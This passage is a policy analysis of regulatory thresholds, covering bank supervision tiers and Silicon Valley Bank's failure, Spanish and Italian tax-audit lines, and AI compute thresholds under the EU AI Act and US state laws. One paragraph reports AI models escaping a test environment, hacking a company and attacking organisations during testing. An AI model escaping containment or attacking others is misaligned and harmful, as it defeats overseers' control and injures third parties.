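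The estimated saving of $270 million is probably too high, because it applies the benefit at an average bank to all bank assets, most of which belong to large banks. In the simulation of earlier hiring, failures fell about half as much when weighted by assets. But even half of $270 million would be well above the cost.

### Similar banks in different districts

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention. They could do this because supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in their own district, even if those banks would not be among the largest in another district. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that these banks receive 86% more supervisory hours, after controlling for size and rating.

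The study matched these top-ranked banks with banks of similar size, complexity and business that were not among the largest in their own districts. The top-ranked banks had 15–25% fewer bad loans as a share of their lending, and their earnings were steadier. The difference was greatest in downturns. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with 9–10% less volatile earnings, which the study equates to holding 1.5 to 2 percentage points more capital.

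The extra attention did not noticeably reduce the banks' profits or growth, so the banks that got less of it carried more risk without earning more. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that their matching could have missed other advantages a leading local bank might have, such as weaker competition.

Eisenbach and colleagues' result also suggests that the Fed could reduce average risk by ignoring local rankings. In their model, spreading the extra supervisory hours across each district would cut the average bank's chance of severe stress by 0.57 percentage points, but asset-weighted risk would barely change.

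### Silicon Valley Bank crosses the line

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they had raised from investors, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began withdrawing their deposits, most of which were above the deposit insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. It failed on 10 March with about $212 billion in assets.

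SVB was in the regional group for most of its growth. The Fed's scheduled hours on SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The Fed's supervisory staff also shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while bank assets grew by 37%. SVB's examiners came from teams that mostly dealt with smaller banks. They gave its liquidity the top rating and, following the guidelines for smaller firms, did only limited reviews of it. They also judged its board "effective" throughout this period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

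| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Fed raises the line for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| February 2021 | SVB moves into the large-bank group |
| July 2021 | The old team issues its last ratings, all satisfactory, and the new team takes over |
| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | It reports serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
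| August 2022 | The Fed downgrades SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Supervisors issue a formal finding on how SVB models interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | SVB fails while a supervisory agreement to fix its problems is still in draft |

The Federal Reserve found that supervisors had not stepped up their work as SVB approached $100 billion in assets, partly because senior officials did not want them to "pull forward" the large-bank rules. Staff described the resulting abrupt change, when SVB moved to a new supervisory group, as a "cliff effect". The old team had about eight people and the new one was to have 20, but the San Francisco Reserve Bank asked for the extra staff only after SVB had moved, and the new team still had just 15 full-time staff in December 2022.

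Even for banks above the line, the rules took effect slowly. SVB would have had its first Fed stress test in 2024, more than two years after qualifying for one.

When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Only seven dated from February 2021 or earlier, and those concerned technology, data and suppliers. All six liquidity findings from November 2021 were still open 16 months later.

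### Whether the tier was to blame

In a review published seven weeks after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It also found that supervisors underestimated the bank's weaknesses and were too slow to make it fix the ones they identified, and that the looser rules and less assertive approach adopted from 2018 made supervision worse. It concluded that moving the line to $100 billion delayed large-bank supervision of SVB by at least three years. The Fed's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) likewise found that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth and that the Fed had handled the bank's move between supervisory groups badly.

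Others think the tier had little to do with Silicon Valley Bank's failure. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors already had considerable powers but had not used them to address the basic financial risks that caused the failure. On this view, tougher rules would not have helped. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* also accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors, but points to inflation and the Fed's tightening of financial conditions rather than the 2018 law.

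Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned a later independent review, which also found that examiners were slow to act, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. She blames this on committees that blurred responsibility for decisions.

As critics point out, SVB's tier does not explain everything. The bank spent its last two years in the upper tier, where a larger team of supervisors found serious problems. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors also noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022.

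But the years in the lower tier seem to have slowed the new team down. In autumn 2021 it considered giving SVB a failing grade for governance, but officials decided they did not yet have enough evidence, given that the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The good rating from light supervision made it harder to act once closer supervision began. Some English schools similarly kept a top grade long after the inspection that justified it.

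It is unclear whether earlier large-bank supervision would have saved SVB. The Fed calculates that under the pre-2019 rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets those rules required in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023. Filling that gap would have helped, but SVB stood to lose about 85% of its deposits in two days. Earlier supervision might have helped more by making managers confront the problem sooner.

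The fall in supervisory hours looks too small to explain SVB's failure on its own. By Eisenbach and colleagues' estimate, a 40% cut in hours raises a bank's chance of severe stress the next year by about 1.2 percentage points on average. The effect could have been larger at SVB, which was tripling in size and had an unusual set of customers, because the average is based mostly on ordinary banks.

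Both of the Fed's reviews also deserve some caution. Fed staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the first, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that they worked quickly and with hindsight. Michael Barr, the vice chair who requested that review, later proposed stronger rules, while Bowman's review supports a plan to reorganise supervision. Both reviews nevertheless found that supervisors took too long to act on what they knew.

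### Staying under a line or jumping over it

SVB hired consultants to prepare for crossing the $100 billion line rather than trying to stay below it. Other banks do seem to avoid crossing the size lines. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* that banks just below the $10 billion and $50 billion lines grew more slowly after the Dodd-Frank Act.

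Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated how much the rules cost banks from the way banks bunch just below the size lines. The more profit a bank gives up to stay below a line, the more it must expect the rules to cost. The estimated costs were substantial, but much lower than banks claimed.

These studies measure how banks react to everything that changes at a size line, including but not limited to closer supervision. A bank that crosses $10 billion in assets also faces a cap on debit-card fees. Hirtle and colleagues found that extra supervisory attention did not slow growth, which suggests that banks may be avoiding the rules more than the supervisors.

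A size line can also encourage mergers. Suppose a bank with $9.8 billion in assets earns 1% a year on them, and crossing $10 billion would cost it $20 million a year. Growing by $500 million would add only $5 million in profit, so the bank is better off staying below the line. Buying a bank with $4 billion in assets would add $40 million, which covers the cost of crossing if the purchase price is reasonable. The line could therefore lead some banks to stop growing and others to grow suddenly, leaving supervisors little time to prepare.

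Because some banks slow their growth to stay under a line, the banks just below it are partly self-selected, as are Spanish firms just under the tax agency's revenue line. Comparing these banks with those just above the line would therefore not isolate the effect of supervision. Slower growth is not evidence that a bank is careless, and it may even make the bank safer.

Some of the stricter requirements used to apply at $250 billion in total assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. The Federal Reserve notes that if those rules had stayed in place, SVB might have managed both figures to stay below the thresholds.

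### Plans to raise the lines

In late 2026, the size thresholds set by the 2018 law and the Fed's changes still apply, but they may soon change. In June, two bank trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, asked the Fed to raise the 2019 thresholds and then adjust them automatically (*ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). They argue that a fixed threshold covers more banks every year simply because prices and the economy grow.

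Bowman said in October that the Fed would consider raising its fixed-dollar lines and updating them every five years for inflation and economic growth. The Fed was still considering the five-year updates on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. If the economy grew by 5% a year in dollar terms, a $100 billion line would rise to about $128 billion after five years. A bank growing at that rate would stay in its tier, but one growing as fast as SVB would still cross the line.

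Bowman also plans to group the Fed's supervisors into five regions, each with a leader responsible for its decisions, The Standard reports. That could speed up action against banks with known problems. But Bowman has cut staff, which could leave less time for supervising banks below the size lines unless the Fed spends less time on those above them.

Raising a size line does not make the change in supervision at that line less abrupt. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed that supervision should intensify steadily as a bank grows, with more continuity between the teams on either side of the line. Under that approach, supervisors would have added staff and examined SVB's liquidity in depth while the bank still had less than $100 billion in assets.

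## Spanish firms that stay below the tax agency's revenue line

Spain's tax agency monitors firms more closely once they report more than €6 million in annual revenue, but crossing that line does not change the taxes they owe. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that unusually many firms report revenue just below it. This is clearer evidence of organisations avoiding closer supervision than banks staying below a size line, because the banks may be avoiding new rules instead.

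### The Large Taxpayers Unit

Spain set up its Large Taxpayers Unit in 1995 for firms with revenue above 1 billion pesetas, or €6.01 million. A firm that reports more than this comes under the unit the next year, and the unit also reviews the firm's returns for the year just ended. A firm whose revenue falls back below the line leaves the unit.

The agency's computers check every firm's returns against its accounts and against what its customers, suppliers and banks report. Above the line, the agency has more auditors per firm to follow up mismatches, and they are better qualified. An earlier draft, *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015), reports that 125 highly qualified auditors covered about 30,000 firms and made intensive checks on about 11% of them each year, mostly by electronic notice.

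These tiers are based on an attribute, revenue, that firms report themselves. Under-reporting revenue is a common way to evade tax, so hiding some sales can both cut a firm's tax bill and keep it in the lower tier.

### Counting the firms just below the line

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used 285,570 sets of annual accounts from 1995 to 2007, from firms with revenue between about €3 million and €9 million. They grouped the accounts into revenue bands about €60,000 wide and counted the firms in each.

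Without a line, the number of firms in each revenue slice should fall smoothly as revenue rises, because there are fewer large firms than small ones. The researchers estimated this smooth curve from the slices on both sides of the line, leaving out a stretch around it that starts at €5.7 million, near where the count stops falling and begins to rise. They raised the upper end of the stretch until the number of firms missing above the line roughly matched the number of extra firms below it, which happened at €6.53 million.

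Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms in each slice near the line. The five slices just below it should then hold 500 firms, but they hold 700. The 200 extra firms must have come from above the line, where they would have filled two slices. If every firm within reach of the line had moved, those two slices would now be empty, and the firm that moved furthest would have come from €120,000 above the line:

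200 ÷ 100 × €60,000 = €120,000

But suppose the slices just above the line still hold 68 firms each. Only 32 firms have left each slice, so the 200 extra firms must have come from a wider range:

200 ÷ 32 × €60,000 = €375,000

The actual results are close to these. The online appendix to the published article, *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2017), gives an estimate of €121,000 across all firms within reach, including those that did not move. For firms that were able and willing to move, the estimate is €382,000, or about 6% of their revenue. The point where the actual count rejoins the curve gives an upper limit of €520,000.

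The estimates depend somewhat on how the researchers draw the curve. Other reasonable choices give between €106,000 and €151,000 instead of €121,000, and the 2015 draft had €94,000. The €375,000 in the worked example applies to the firm that moved furthest. If firms moved equally from every part of the range, the average firm gave up or hid about half that much revenue.

Most firms near the line did not react. The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the firms expected just above it were still there. The 2015 draft estimates that about 250 firms a year bunched below the line, or roughly 1% of the firms in the sample.

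A tax break for small firms does not explain the bunching. Spain taxed part of their profits at 30% instead of 35%, and raised the revenue limit for this discount several times. Firms bunched at the limit only in 2004, when it coincided with the €6 million line. The discount was worth at most about €6,000 a year, so firms that made an effort to avoid the Large Taxpayers Unit probably expected it to cost them more.

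### Making fewer sales or hiding them

A firm can stay below the line by selling less or by reporting less than it sells. The bunching count is the same either way, but the firm's reported costs should differ. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez worked out how costs as a share of reported revenue should change from just below the line to just above it.

| What the bunching firms are doing | Materials | Wages |
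|---|---|---|
| Producing less | Share rises | Share rises |
| Hiding revenue | Share falls | Share falls |
| Hiding revenue, overstating materials and understating wages | Share falls | Share rises |
| *Actual data* | *Falls from almost 80% to 78%* | *Rises from 10% to 11%* |

In the model, firms that would otherwise be above the line are more productive than those already below it. If the more productive firms stayed below the line by cutting production, they would need fewer materials and workers for each euro of sales, so costs just below the line would look low relative to sales. If they hid sales instead, they would still have the costs of their true output, which would look high relative to the revenue they reported.

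Materials and wages moved in opposite directions, which fits neither of these explanations but does fit firms that also falsify their costs. Overstating materials reduces corporate tax and value-added tax (VAT), and paying some wages in cash avoids payroll tax.

The wage result is harder to explain by tax alone. At the rates of the time, hiding €100 of wages saved a firm €38 in payroll tax but lost it a deduction worth about €46 at the standard corporate tax rate. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez suggest that firms hid wages to avoid the costs of Spain's labour rules and to be able to cut pay in a bad year, which is difficult with official wages.

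Another possibility is that firms with many workers find it harder to bunch below the line, since more people would have to keep quiet about the false accounts. The firms left just below the line would then have low wage costs without hiding any. The researchers reject this because industries with more workers per firm did not bunch less, but they had only 16 industries to compare. An earlier paper, *Firms’ Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2013), has better evidence against it. Firms just below the line reported lower average pay than those just above but a similar number of employees, which looks more like hidden wages than a different kind of business.

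The evidence makes it unlikely that the bunching firms were only producing less, but it does not show how many produced less. Some firms may also have split in two. The line applies to each company separately unless the companies file taxes as a group, so an owner can move some sales to a second company. The tax agency has documented cases of this.

### Why wholesalers bunch more than restaurants

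Bunching was stronger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses. The appendix gives a response of €138,000 for wholesalers and €154,000 for metal manufacturers, but €81,000 for retailers and €95,000 for restaurants and hotels. Across the 16 industries, the response was about €7,000 smaller for each additional 10 percentage points of sales made to consumers.

This is probably because auditors can trace sales between businesses. A shop that buys from a wholesaler records the purchase to claim back the VAT, and both firms must tell the tax agency how much they traded with each other. If the wholesaler leaves out the sale, the two reports don't match, and an auditor with enough time can find out why. A restaurant's customers rarely keep their receipts, so even a skilled auditor may have nothing to check.

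This relationship is fairly loose, and it was not statistically significant among firms with fewer employees than the median. If it holds, firms try hardest to avoid inspections when those inspections are likely to detect evasion. Weak bunching among restaurants would then not be evidence that they are honest, because they may evade just as much tax but have less to fear from the Large Taxpayers Unit.

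### Growth on the way to the line

According to the 2013 paper, about 61% of firms between 1999 and 2007 reported higher revenue the following year, but only about 55% of firms just below the line did. The median growth rate also dropped sharply between €5 million and €6 million in revenue and recovered above the line.

Firms that reported revenue between €5.75 million and €6 million had a 14.8% chance of being in the same range a year later, compared with the 8.4% expected from the pattern at other sizes. Most had left the range by then, so the line seems to delay growth more often than it stops it. These figures are for reported revenue, so a firm that hides its extra sales may be growing normally.

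Firms bunched strongly below the line if their revenue had risen since the previous year, but hardly at all if it had fallen. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez think this is because much of the burden of entering the upper tier is one-off. A firm that has kept a second set of accounts must give it up on entering, and would find it hard to start again after leaving the tier. Tax officials also told them that firms in small regions, where the local auditors know every large company, often move their headquarters to a big city to be less conspicuous.

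The response was much smaller in the recession. By the simple measure that counts all firms within reach of the revenue line, it fell from €86,000 in 1999–2007 to €26,000 in 2008–2011, when far fewer firms were growing.

### What the firms below the line get away with

Taxable profit averaged about 5% of reported revenue below the line and 6% above it. Reported value added, which approximates the amount subject to VAT, was about 19% of revenue below the line and 22% above it. Both gaps also appeared among firms well away from the line, so the few firms that bunch just below it can't account for them. The most likely explanation is that closer monitoring makes firms report more of what they owe.

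That is a benefit of being in the upper tier, not proof that the scheme made the lower tier worse. The data begin in 1995, the year the unit opened, so they cannot show whether firms at €4 million reported more before then. In the researchers' model, the unit has no effect on such firms, so the model would not capture the effect if the agency took auditors away from them to staff the unit.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that Spain should extend closer monitoring to smaller firms. In the 2015 draft, they estimate that each added firm would report about €60,000 more taxable profit and pay €19,500 more corporate tax. The gain to society they count is the effort the firm no longer puts into hiding income, such as keeping false accounts or refusing card payments. They exclude the extra tax because the government gains only what the firm loses. They value the saved effort at €3,300 a year,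 or up to €57,000 if they include other taxes, while the extra monitoring would cost €250 to €333.

The €3,300 estimate rests on a strong assumption. Firms just above the line could have avoided the €19,500 by reporting slightly less revenue, so Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez infer that doing so would have cost them at least as much. But they acknowledge that some owners may not have known about the line. Others may have been honest, and an honest firm has no spending on false accounts to save when closer monitoring begins. Even so, the cost would exceed the gain only if the estimate were about ten times too high.

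The cost estimate also assumes that the agency hires more auditors. Between 1995 and 2007, the number of firms the unit oversaw rose from 11,107 to 34,923, mainly because of inflation and economic growth, while its staff hardly increased. Lowering the line without hiring would leave fewer auditors per firm, so firms above it would have less to fear from the unit.

### Publishing the audit rule in Italy

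Spanish firms can bunch just below the line because they know where it is. This may not be a good reason for tax agencies to keep such lines secret, because *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) found that publishing one in Italy probably increased the revenue that businesses declared.

Italy's Sector Studies were an audit system for self-employed people and firms with revenue below €5.2 million. The tax agency used detailed information submitted by each business to estimate how much revenue a business like it should have. Just before the filing season, the agency released software that let taxpayers calculate this "presumed revenue". Anyone who declared at least that much was exempt from audits under the system. Declaring more revenue therefore moved a business into the lower tier, the opposite of its effect in Spain.

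Publishing the line still leads some businesses to declare less revenue. Suppose 100 businesses each have a presumed revenue of €100,000. If the agency kept this figure secret, 60 would declare €85,000 and 40 would declare €110,000. Once the agency publishes it, half of each group moves to exactly €100,000. The 30 businesses that move up add €450,000 to declared revenue, and the 20 that move down remove €200,000, a net gain of €250,000. If 30 businesses had been below the line and 70 above it, the same behaviour would have reduced declared revenue by €125,000.

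Di Gregorio and Paradisi used more than 26 million files from 2007 to 2016 to find out which effect was larger. Many taxpayers declared exactly their presumed revenue or just above it, and this bunching was greater where taxpayers had more opportunity and reason to evade. The researchers used differences in bunching between places, industries and tax rates to model how much people would have declared if the line had been secret.

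Publishing the revenue line raised declared revenue by an estimated 6.3% to 7.7% on average. The lower figure assumes that, if the line had been secret, every taxpayer would have expected the high audit risk that actually applied only below it. Publication still raised declared revenue under that assumption because it gave taxpayers a target. Reaching the line made them much safer at once, whereas declaring a little more under a uniform risk would have made them only slightly safer.

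This comparison relies on a model because the researchers had no period of secrecy to observe. They also studied a real change in Italy, which from 2011 gave businesses that met their presumed revenue more protection from audits and promised to scrutinise the rest more closely. Italy introduced this "reward regime" in some industries before others, so the researchers could compare industries that had it with those that did not yet have it.

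Businesses moved towards the line from both sides, with those that had been below it declaring more revenue relative to their presumed figure and those that had been above it declaring less. Overall, reported profits rose by an average of 16.2% over six years in the industries with the new rules. Businesses could not easily cancel out the extra revenue by inventing costs, because higher reported costs also raised their presumed revenue.

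The line was already public when the reform changed the audit risks on either side of it, so the 16.2% does not measure the effect of publishing the line. It does support the model's main prediction, including the unwelcome part about businesses above the line. These businesses had been declaring more than the agency required, and they declared less when it gave them more protection, much as the audit firms in Aobdia's study cut their hours after passing an inspection.

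A published line therefore does not necessarily reduce compliance overall. Italian businesses benefited from declaring more revenue, whereas Spanish firms benefit from declaring less. How businesses can respond also depends on when they learn the line. Italian businesses learned their presumed revenue after the year had ended, so they could change what they declared but not what they had sold. Spanish firms know the line years in advance, so they can change their sales as well. Employers reporting to OSHA did not know the cut-offs when they reported, and they showed no sign of bunching.

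## Compute and capability thresholds for AI developers

AI developers, like Spanish firms, know in advance where the main regulatory thresholds are. Most are set by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the threshold in California and New York is 10²⁶. These tiers are attribute-based and use compute as a rough guide to what a model can do.

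Crossing a line always brings a developer more duties. It doesn't always bring inspectors, and under the American state laws it brings none.

### The European line

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The model's provider, usually its developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will.

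The presumption can be wrong in either direction. A provider above the line can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer just under 10²⁵ FLOP therefore can't be sure of staying in the lower tier, unlike a Spanish firm that reports €5.9 million in revenue.

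The Act counts all the computation that makes a model more capable before release. That includes the main training run, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and generating synthetic training data.

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model stays below the threshold, but one that uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes a provider and takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

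A modifier that can't know or estimate the original model's compute instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. In the example, this would reduce the modifier's threshold to a third of its level. The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose further training counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). These rules come from Commission guidelines, which don't bind the courts.

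### Two lines in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A similar bill in Illinois was awaiting the governor's signature in June, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

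| Line | Main duties just below | Main duties just above |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ FLOP | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | The same, plus model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California and New York: 10²⁶ FLOP | None under these laws | A short public report on each new model, incident reports, and no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
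| California and New York: $500 million in revenue, for developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | As in the row above | The same, plus a published safety framework that the developer must follow, published risk assessments, and regular summaries of the risks from using models internally |

Crossing the European threshold has an additional consequence for open-source developers, who lose any exemption they had from the documentation duties.

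In both states, the middle tier has duties but hardly any penalties. A small company with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. It has 15 days to report in California and will have 72 hours in New York. But both laws provide civil penalties only for large frontier developers. California's law does let safety staff at a frontier developer of any size sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger.

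The penalties for large developers are modest too. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations. An EU fine for the same company could reach 3% of revenue, or $15 million.

California's legislators knew that SB 53's thresholds would leave out some risk. The law states that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

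No federal statute overrides these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the attempts so far, including a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. It originally barred states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The rewrite would also require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,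 2026). This requirement would depend on what a developer does with its models as well as on their size.

### Who can inspect a developer

The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can then order changes or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Office can also demand documents relating to the basic duties that apply to models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

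Officials have a separate power to enter premises, which covers only certain AI systems, mainly those a company builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment clarified this power this summer. Officials could therefore use it to visit a developer and investigate its chatbot, but not the underlying model.

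The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. That duty applies both above and below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so companies in the lower tier could also receive a request.

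The Commission's next requests for information followed accidents. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for details and is planning formal proceedings against them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission does not appear to have tested a model itself or entered a developer's premises.

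The AI Office had good reason to watch these companies, yet it learned of some incidents from the press. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because developers don't always know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

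It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. Some lawyers say it does not apply during testing. Punto Informatico reports in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that a Commission official agreed, but said the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that view, a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP could spend months in testing with little European supervision. California, by contrast, already requires large frontier developers to report on the risks of using their models internally.

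The AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Federal Reserve devoted the equivalent of three or four full-time supervisors to the average American bank with more than $10 billion in assets. At that rate, 36 people could cover only about ten developers. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI thinks the AI Office should in any case concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

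The American state laws rely on publication and incident reports. Under California's SB 53, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York developers will report to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and the large developers will share the cost of running it. Neither SB 53 nor the bill text published by the New York State Senate gives these offices the power to test a model or enter a building, but the New York office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

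At the federal level, a Commerce Department centre tests models for national security risks, but only under voluntary agreements with developers (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). A draft bill from June would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold would have been exempt from these audits.

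### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or duties. For example, a developer might tighten security once a model can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer can add up training compute, but someone has to test for an ability like this and judge whether the results show that the model has reached the threshold.

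In most cases, developers define and assess their own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and what they do when a model crosses one, but it does not set the thresholds. A developer can change a threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it, but not for choosing a lenient one. OSHA, by contrast, sets its cut-off itself, although it also relies on figures that employers report.

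A capability threshold can leave a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a developer's policy calls for extra safeguards once AI doubles the speed of its research. An outside evaluator uses the developer's internal data to estimate that the speed has doubled. The developer credits more of the progress to new staff and extra chips, estimates that AI has raised the speed by only 60%, and concludes that it is still below the threshold.

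Under SB 53, a developer's conclusion that its model is below its own threshold would probably stand, provided it was reasonable and made in good faith. The law requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it gives those evaluators no right to see internal data and no role in the decision. A developer that wanted to stay below its threshold could refuse them access. The European Commission, by contrast, can overrule a provider that argues its model is not among the most capable, and it can run its own tests.

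### Who is near the lines

No public register lists models by training compute. The reports that SB 53 requires don't have to include training compute. Providers in the EU must record it, but in documents they give the AI Office on request. Any published count of models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP therefore depends partly on outsiders' estimates, which are least reliable for models near a threshold.

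A common rule of thumb shows why. Training compute is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. If an outsider knows only that the developer used between 10 and 30 trillion tokens, the estimate ranges from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model could be on either side of the European threshold. Any undisclosed fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adds to the uncertainty.

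The companies near each threshold also change quickly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so when the leading developers reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a company 20 months behind them is reaching 10²⁵. Developers well behind the leaders therefore reach the European threshold sooner than the American ones, and all of these thresholds cover more companies each year unless regulators raise them.

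The heavier duties in California and New York also depend on revenue, so a young company that has raised billions from investors but sells little could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid them. A laboratory of the same size owned by a large technology company would face those duties if it trained such a model, because its parent's revenue counts towards the threshold.

### The case for counting compute, and the case against

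A regulator needs to know before harm occurs which developers a rule covers. A developer can calculate a training run's compute while planning it, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Ansari adds that large training runs are detectable because they need a lot of equipment and power, and that governments can restrict access to the chips. SB 53 directs the agency that reviews its definitions to favour ones that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

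In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advise policymakers to be ready to replace the metric a threshold uses, not just update its value.

Compute thresholds are imperfect because risk does not jump at a round number. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is probably about as dangerous as a similar one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the Act requires safety evaluations only for the second, unless the Commission designates the first. Any threshold on a continuous measure has this problem, including OSHA's injury-rate cutoffs and the Federal Reserve's asset thresholds.

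Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 4 × 10²⁵ in two years. The later model would be just as capable but would fall outside the California and New York laws. Efficiency gains therefore let models with dangerous abilities fall below a fixed threshold, even as growing budgets push more models above it.

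Verification is also weak. Ansari points out that the EU and US rules have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Developers might keep the reported figure down by splitting training between organisations or by distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. By contrast, Spain's tax agency can compare a firm's reported sales with the purchases its customers report.

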